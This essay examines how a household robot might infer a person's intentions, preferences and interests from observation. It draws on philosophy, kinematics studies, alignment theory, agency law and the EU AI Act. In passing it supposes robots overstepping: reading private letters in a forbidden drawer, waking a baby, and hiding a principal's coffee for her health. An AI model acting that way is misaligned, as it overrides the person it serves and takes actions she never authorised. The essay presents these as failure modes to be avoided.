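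A man is moving his arm, pumping water, filling a tank and poisoning a household. He is also tightening certain muscles, casting a shadow that looks like a face, and making the pump click in a rhythm. These are all true descriptions of a single action, but he isn't doing all of them intentionally. Anscombe's test, which the University of Notre Dame's *Anscombe’s Intention* illustrates with this case, is to ask him why he is doing each one. The action is intentional under a description if he gives a reason, but not if he replies that he didn't know he was doing it. His reasons also put the descriptions in order, since he moves his arm to pump, pumps to fill the tank, and fills the tank to poison the household.

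A camera could record the man's arm, the water and perhaps even the poison. But he would move in the same way whether he meant to poison people, didn't know about the poison, or knew and didn't care because he only wanted his wages. If he didn't know, he would be filling the tank intentionally but poisoning people by accident. In all three cases, an observer who concluded that he wanted a full tank would be right. A robot that then helped him pump would be an accomplice to murder if he meant to poison people, and if he didn't know about the poison, it would be helping him do something that might horrify him.

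Anscombe adds a condition that an observer could sometimes use. The man can't be pumping in order to kill if he accepts that pumping won't kill anyone. So if he keeps pumping after seeing somebody replace the poisoned water with clean water, killing probably wasn't his aim. The observer would have to happen to see the swap, and would need to know that the man had noticed it.

Anscombe thinks we can usually tell what people are intentionally doing just by looking, and that what someone physically does is the first thing to consider, as Speaks (2004) explains in *A guide to Anscombe’s Intention, §§1-31*. That is true of most of what happens in a kitchen, but baking a cake also uses up the eggs, warms the room and wakes the baby. If the robot treats every regular effect of Anna's baking as something she wants, it may deliberately wake the baby next time.

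### The same movements with opposite intentions

Pierre Jacob and Marc Jeannerod imagined a surgeon, Dr Jekyll, who removes the appendixes of anaesthetised patients. He is also Mr Hyde, a sadist who makes the same cuts in people who are paralysed but awake. Jacob (2008), in *What Do Mirror Neurons Contribute to Human Social Cognition?*, uses the case to distinguish several levels of intention. A motor intention guides the hand and is the same for Jekyll and Hyde. A prior intention is the movement's purpose, and a social intention aims to affect another person.

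The same motor intention can serve many other intentions. For example, the same press of a switch can turn a light on or off. A woman who points at her watch in front of a friend may mean that she wants to leave the party or that the watch is wrong.

*The motor theory of social cognition* (Jacob and Jeannerod, 2005) argues against the idea that people understand each other by inwardly copying the movements they see. Its Jekyll and Hyde case is less of a problem for a robot, which can look at more than the surgeon's hands. Anaesthetic equipment would help it tell Jekyll from Hyde, much as flour helps it tell baking from frying. Jacob thinks that people, too, often use such cues to work out an intention before their motor system predicts the next movement. But the setting doesn't always help, because a surgeon who cares only about the fee and one who cares about the patient may do the same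 operation in the same room.

*Decoding intentions from movement kinematics* (Cavallo, Koul and colleagues, 2016) questioned whether movements made with different intentions are really the same. Seventeen people reached for a bottle, either to pour water into a small glass or to drink from the bottle. Cameras tracked 20 markers on each person's hand, and the researchers calculated 16 features of the movement, such as wrist height, at ten points during the reach. A statistical classifier used these measurements to identify the intention correctly 92.3 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing.

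People did much worse. They watched videos that stopped when the fingers touched the bottle, then chose between pouring and drinking:

- In the first experiment, 18 people saw the 100 most typical movements. The researchers scored them on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and they averaged 0.61.
- In the second, 17 people saw 256 movements, including the untypical ones. They were right 52 per cent of the time, which is no better than chance.
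- In the third, 17 people saw 100 movements that a model had picked as the easiest to read. They were right 68 per cent of the time.

Later results are also mixed. Viewers in *Action Observation Areas Represent Intentions From Subtle Kinematic Features* judged the intention correctly about 74 per cent of the time. But *Adults Do Not Distinguish Action Intentions Based on Movement Kinematics* found no such ability when the scenes were more natural than the usual close-up of an arm and an object.

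A machine with good enough sensors may therefore detect intentions in a person's grasp that other people miss. However, the classifier had only two intentions to choose from and received precise measurements of the hand, so its score doesn't show how well a robot would do when watching someone from across a cluttered kitchen.

These studies also don't resolve the case of Jekyll and Hyde. As *The visible face of intention* explains, experimenters keep the object and setting the same and vary what the person will do next. In an early experiment, people about to fit a disk carefully into place slowed down for longer as they reached for it than people about to throw it. It makes sense to pick something up differently if you are going to move it differently. But Jekyll and Hyde also make the same next movement, and differ only in why they make it. Similarly, Anna's grip on a bottle may show that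 she is about to pour, but probably not whether the water is for herself or her guest.

Some evidence suggests that movements can reveal more than the next step. Cavallo and colleagues cite an experiment in which viewers could tell whether somebody was grasping an object to cooperate with a partner or compete with an opponent. They add that other researchers have had trouble replicating early findings of this kind.

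### Wishes that leave no trace

Some of what Anna wants has no effect on her present movements at all:

- **Conditional wishes.** She wants the robot to close the windows if it rains. On a dry day, she behaves just like someone who wants them left open whatever the weather.
- **Prohibitions.** She doesn't want the robot to touch the letters in a certain drawer. She reads them herself every evening, so a robot that learns what is allowed by watching her will learn the wrong rule.
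- **Plans for next month.** She has decided to repaint the kitchen but hasn't bought any paint.
- **A wish not to be helped.** She kneads dough by hand because she enjoys it. A robot that counts effort as a cost will conclude that she would be grateful for a machine.

Watching her for longer doesn't resolve the ambiguity, because she behaves the same way with or without the wish. Rain can resolve it, unlike some of the mathematical ambiguities about rewards, but the robot may have to decide what to do before it rains.

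The robot can still decide sensibly by considering how bad a mistake would be. Suppose that help with the dough has a value of 1 to Anna if she welcomes it and −3 if she doesn't. If *p* is the probability that she welcomes it, the average value of helping is *p* − 3(1 − *p*), which is positive only when *p* is above three quarters. If two out of three people who knead by hand would welcome help, the robot should leave her alone, even though she would probably welcome it too.

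Anna could also correct the robot by pulling the bowl away when it reaches for the dough. But by the time she sees the robot at the drawer and can correct it, it may have already read the letters.

### Behaviour staged to mislead

So far, Anna hasn't been trying to hide anything. But the cake may be a surprise for her guest's birthday. When the guest walks in, Anna puts the flour away, takes out a frying pan and starts chopping an onion, as if she were making an omelette. The robot sees the same performance as the guest, even though Anna isn't trying to fool it.

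An inverse planner that takes actions literally could be more confident about a faked goal than about a real one. Ho and colleagues found that people who want to show a goal choose actions that reveal it, and someone faking a goal can do the same. Anna, who is pretending to want an omelette, will pick the actions that look most like making one, whereas someone who really wanted an omelette might wander about looking for a bowl.

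The robot has two advantages over the guest. It can keep watching after the guest leaves, when Anna puts the pan away and gets the flour out again. It could also include "wants the guest to think it's an omelette" in its list of possible goals, which would explain what Anna does both before and after the guest leaves. But it would then have to consider a hidden aim behind everything she does, and most of the time there isn't one. Rahimi and colleagues' assumption that nobody is being deceptive is reasonable for most cooking, but it fails when somebody has a reason to mislead.

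Staging is harder to detect when the false goal and the true one require the same actions throughout. The man at the pump doesn't have to pretend, because his ordinary work is also how he poisons the household. If Anna knows what the robot looks for and wants to mislead it too, she can keep pretending after the guest has gone.

### Instructions, intentions, preferences and interests

Even if the robot knew everything Anna said, planned, chose and needed, it would still have to decide which of these to follow. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel distinguishes several meanings of an aligned system. It might do what a person instructs, what she intends, what her behaviour reveals that she prefers, what she would want if she were rational and well informed, what is in her interests, or what is morally right.

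A principal's instructions, intentions and behavior often point to different actions. Suppose Anna leaves the robot a note asking it to wake her at six every day. A perception-only system wouldn't have this note. Anna intends to go running before work, but she switches off her alarm every morning and sleeps until seven.

| What the robot follows | On a dry morning | In a thunderstorm |
|---|---|---|
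| Her instruction | Wakes her | Wakes her |
| Her intention | Wakes her | Lets her sleep, since she can't run |
| Her revealed preference | Lets her sleep | Lets her sleep |
| Her interests | Depends on whether she needs exercise or sleep more | Probably lets her sleep |

Without the note, the robot sees only that she stays in bed, so it has good evidence of her revealed preference but almost no evidence of her intention. Even her revealed preference depends on the options she had and what she believed about them. For example, if the alarm is broken and she doesn't know it, she didn't choose to sleep until seven.

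The table doesn't show that her intention should always take priority over her behaviour. Anna may have made the plan in January and given it up in March, in which case her behaviour is a better guide than her note. She could tell the robot which of the two to go by, but without language the robot has to guess.

A principal's interests are sometimes easier to see than her intentions. If her sleeve catches fire, a robot can see that she needs help without knowing what she was cooking. In less obvious cases, it needs a view about what is good for people, which it can't get from a camera alone. It also needs a reason to override what she is visibly trying to do. A robot that hid her coffee because she sleeps badly might be right about her health, but most people would still object.

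Gabriel proposes looking for fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could all endorse. This makes more sense for a system that serves millions of people than for a robot that decides when to wake Anna, though even in her kitchen the robot's actions affect somebody else.

### Whose goal counts

Anna opens the window because the oven has made the room hot. Her guest, who is cold, gets up to close it. A robot that observes them well can identify both goals, but it can't tell from their movements which one it should serve. Leaving the window half open might suit neither of them.

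The robot could guess who lives there from signs such as Anna knowing where the flour is and having been in the kitchen yesterday. These signs can mislead it, because a cleaner also knows the kitchen well, and a person who has just moved in may open every cupboard to find a cup. Even a correct guess wouldn't establish who is in charge of the robot. In practice, somebody would probably register Anna as its owner when setting it up. The robot could then use its camera to recognise her face, but her authority would come from the registration.

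LaCroix argues that anyone making a claim about alignment has to specify the principal. He divides possible principals into two groups that can overlap: "shareholders", who make, sell, regulate or use a system, and "stakeholders", whom it affects. A system may be well aligned with one principal and badly aligned with another, and he thinks the most serious failures occur when the people it affects aren't the people who control it. In the kitchen, Anna and the robot's manufacturer are shareholders, and the guest is a stakeholder. The manufacturer may want video for training its next model, Anna may want the robot to remember where she left things, and the guest may not want to be filmed.

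LaCroix points out that as a group grows, its members have fewer specific preferences in common, until only vague ideals such as fairness are left. Adding more principals therefore doesn't give a robot a shared set of human values to follow. He also predicts that alignment will become harder as systems become more general, spread to more settings and affect more kinds of people. He thinks AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein shapes, was comparatively easy to align because it had a narrow, well-defined task and few people with a direct stake in it. A robot for one person living alone would be closer to that case than a robot on a hospital ward.

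One solution is to agree on a fair procedure instead of a shared set of values. Anna and her guest might agree that the person who lives there decides about the window. LaCroix accepts that this can reduce conflict, but replies that the system may still have a badly written objective and people may still be unable to check what it is doing. Anna and her guest also have to agree on the procedure before the robot can use it, and a camera is unlikely to show that they have.

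LaCroix is right that the guest matters, but calling her a principal stretches the word. The robot doesn't act on her behalf, and she can't normally tell it what to do with Anna's things. It can still have a duty not to hurt or film her, much as a decorator working for Anna has a duty not to injure a visitor. It is clearer to treat who gives the orders and whose interests limit them as separate questions.

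### Authority given by conduct

Agency law offers a fairly good way to infer what a principal wants when the principal doesn't speak. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement*, a person can show assent through conduct as well as words. Suppose Anna puts an empty shopping bag and some money by the door every Saturday, and a human helper takes them, buys the usual groceries and puts them away. Anna uses the food and puts the bag out again the next week. By then, the helper can reasonably believe that she wants him to do the shopping, although neither has mentioned it.

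The rule has limits, and most of them matter for a system that only watches:

1. The conduct has to show the agent that the principal wants it to act, which putting out the bag does and taking out eggs for a cake doesn't.
2. The conduct has to come from the principal. If the guest puts out a bag, that doesn't give anyone authority to spend Anna's money, however clear the gesture is.
3. The authority covers what the conduct suggests and whatever is needed to do it. The helper may choose another brand of flour if the usual one has run out, but he can't order a new oven.
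4. Some transactions, such as selling land, often require written authority.
5. The principal can withdraw her assent. If Anna starts doing the shopping herself, the helper should at least wonder whether she still wants him to do it.

Silence can also count as assent, but only when a reasonable person who objected would have said so. A helper who has openly done the shopping for months can rely on silence more safely than a robot whose actions Anna may not have noticed.

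These rules are a useful model for designers, although they don't apply to the robot directly. The *Restatement* treats a computer program as a tool of the person who uses it, so the program can't legally be anybody's agent. The rules also help to work out what Anna's conduct authorises only once it is clear that she is the principal. The robot may not know that, because her guest could put out the same bag in the same way.

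### The EU AI Act

The guest hasn't agreed to let the robot work out what she is thinking, and European law restricts such inferences in some settings. The EU's AI Act counts some systems that infer intentions as "emotion recognition systems". Article 3(39) covers AI systems meant to identify or infer "emotions or intentions of natural persons on the basis of their biometric data", as the law firm Bird & Bird explains in *What is an Emotion Recognition System under the EU’s Artificial Intelligence Act*.

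It is unclear how far this reaches. The Act's introductory notes, called recitals, help with its interpretation, and ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 18 Emotion recognition system* gives eleven examples of emotions or intentions, all of which are emotions, such as happiness and amusement. Physical states such as pain and tiredness don't count, nor does detecting an obvious expression, gesture or movement, unless the system uses it to infer an emotion.

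The source of the inference also matters. The Act defines biometric data as personal data produced by technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. A program that infers from the height of a person's wrist that she intends to pour seems to fit the definition, though none of the examples resembles it. A program that infers from flour and eggs on the counter that someone is about to bake probably doesn't, because it relies on objects rather than the person's body. A household robot is likely to use both kinds of evidence, so its designers may find it hard to say whether it fits the definition.

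The EU AI Act's ban on emotion recognition is narrower than its definition of it. Article 5 prohibits AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* compares this wording with the definition's broader phrase, "emotions or intentions". Read literally, the ban would stop a bakery from using cameras to tell whether its staff are bored, but not from using them to predict which tray a baker is about to pick up. A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to 35 million euros or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

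The reasons for caution are partly scientific. The European Commission's *Recital 44* expresses serious concerns about whether these systems work, because people show emotions differently across cultures and situations, and even one person doesn't show them consistently. It warns that systems inferring emotions or intentions may therefore lead to discrimination. Its evidence is about emotions, so it is a weaker argument against predicting what somebody will do with a bottle.

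The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which include emotion recognition systems. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) notes that it didn't postpone the duty to notify people.

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Definition of emotion recognition systems | 2 February 2025 |
| Ban on inferring emotions at work and in education | 2 February 2025 |
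| Duty to tell people that such a system is operating on them | 2 August 2026 |
| Requirements for high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 |

All of these except the last are in force in December 2026. High-risk systems already on the market before the last date will be covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, which have until August 2030 to comply. Under certain conditions, a provider can also avoid the high-risk classification if its system poses no significant risk of harm, but it has to document that assessment.

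The duty to notify people falls on the "deployer", meaning whoever uses the system under their own authority, but the Act excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. Anna therefore wouldn't have to tell her guests if the robot was inferring their emotions from their faces, though a hotel that put it in its breakfast room would.
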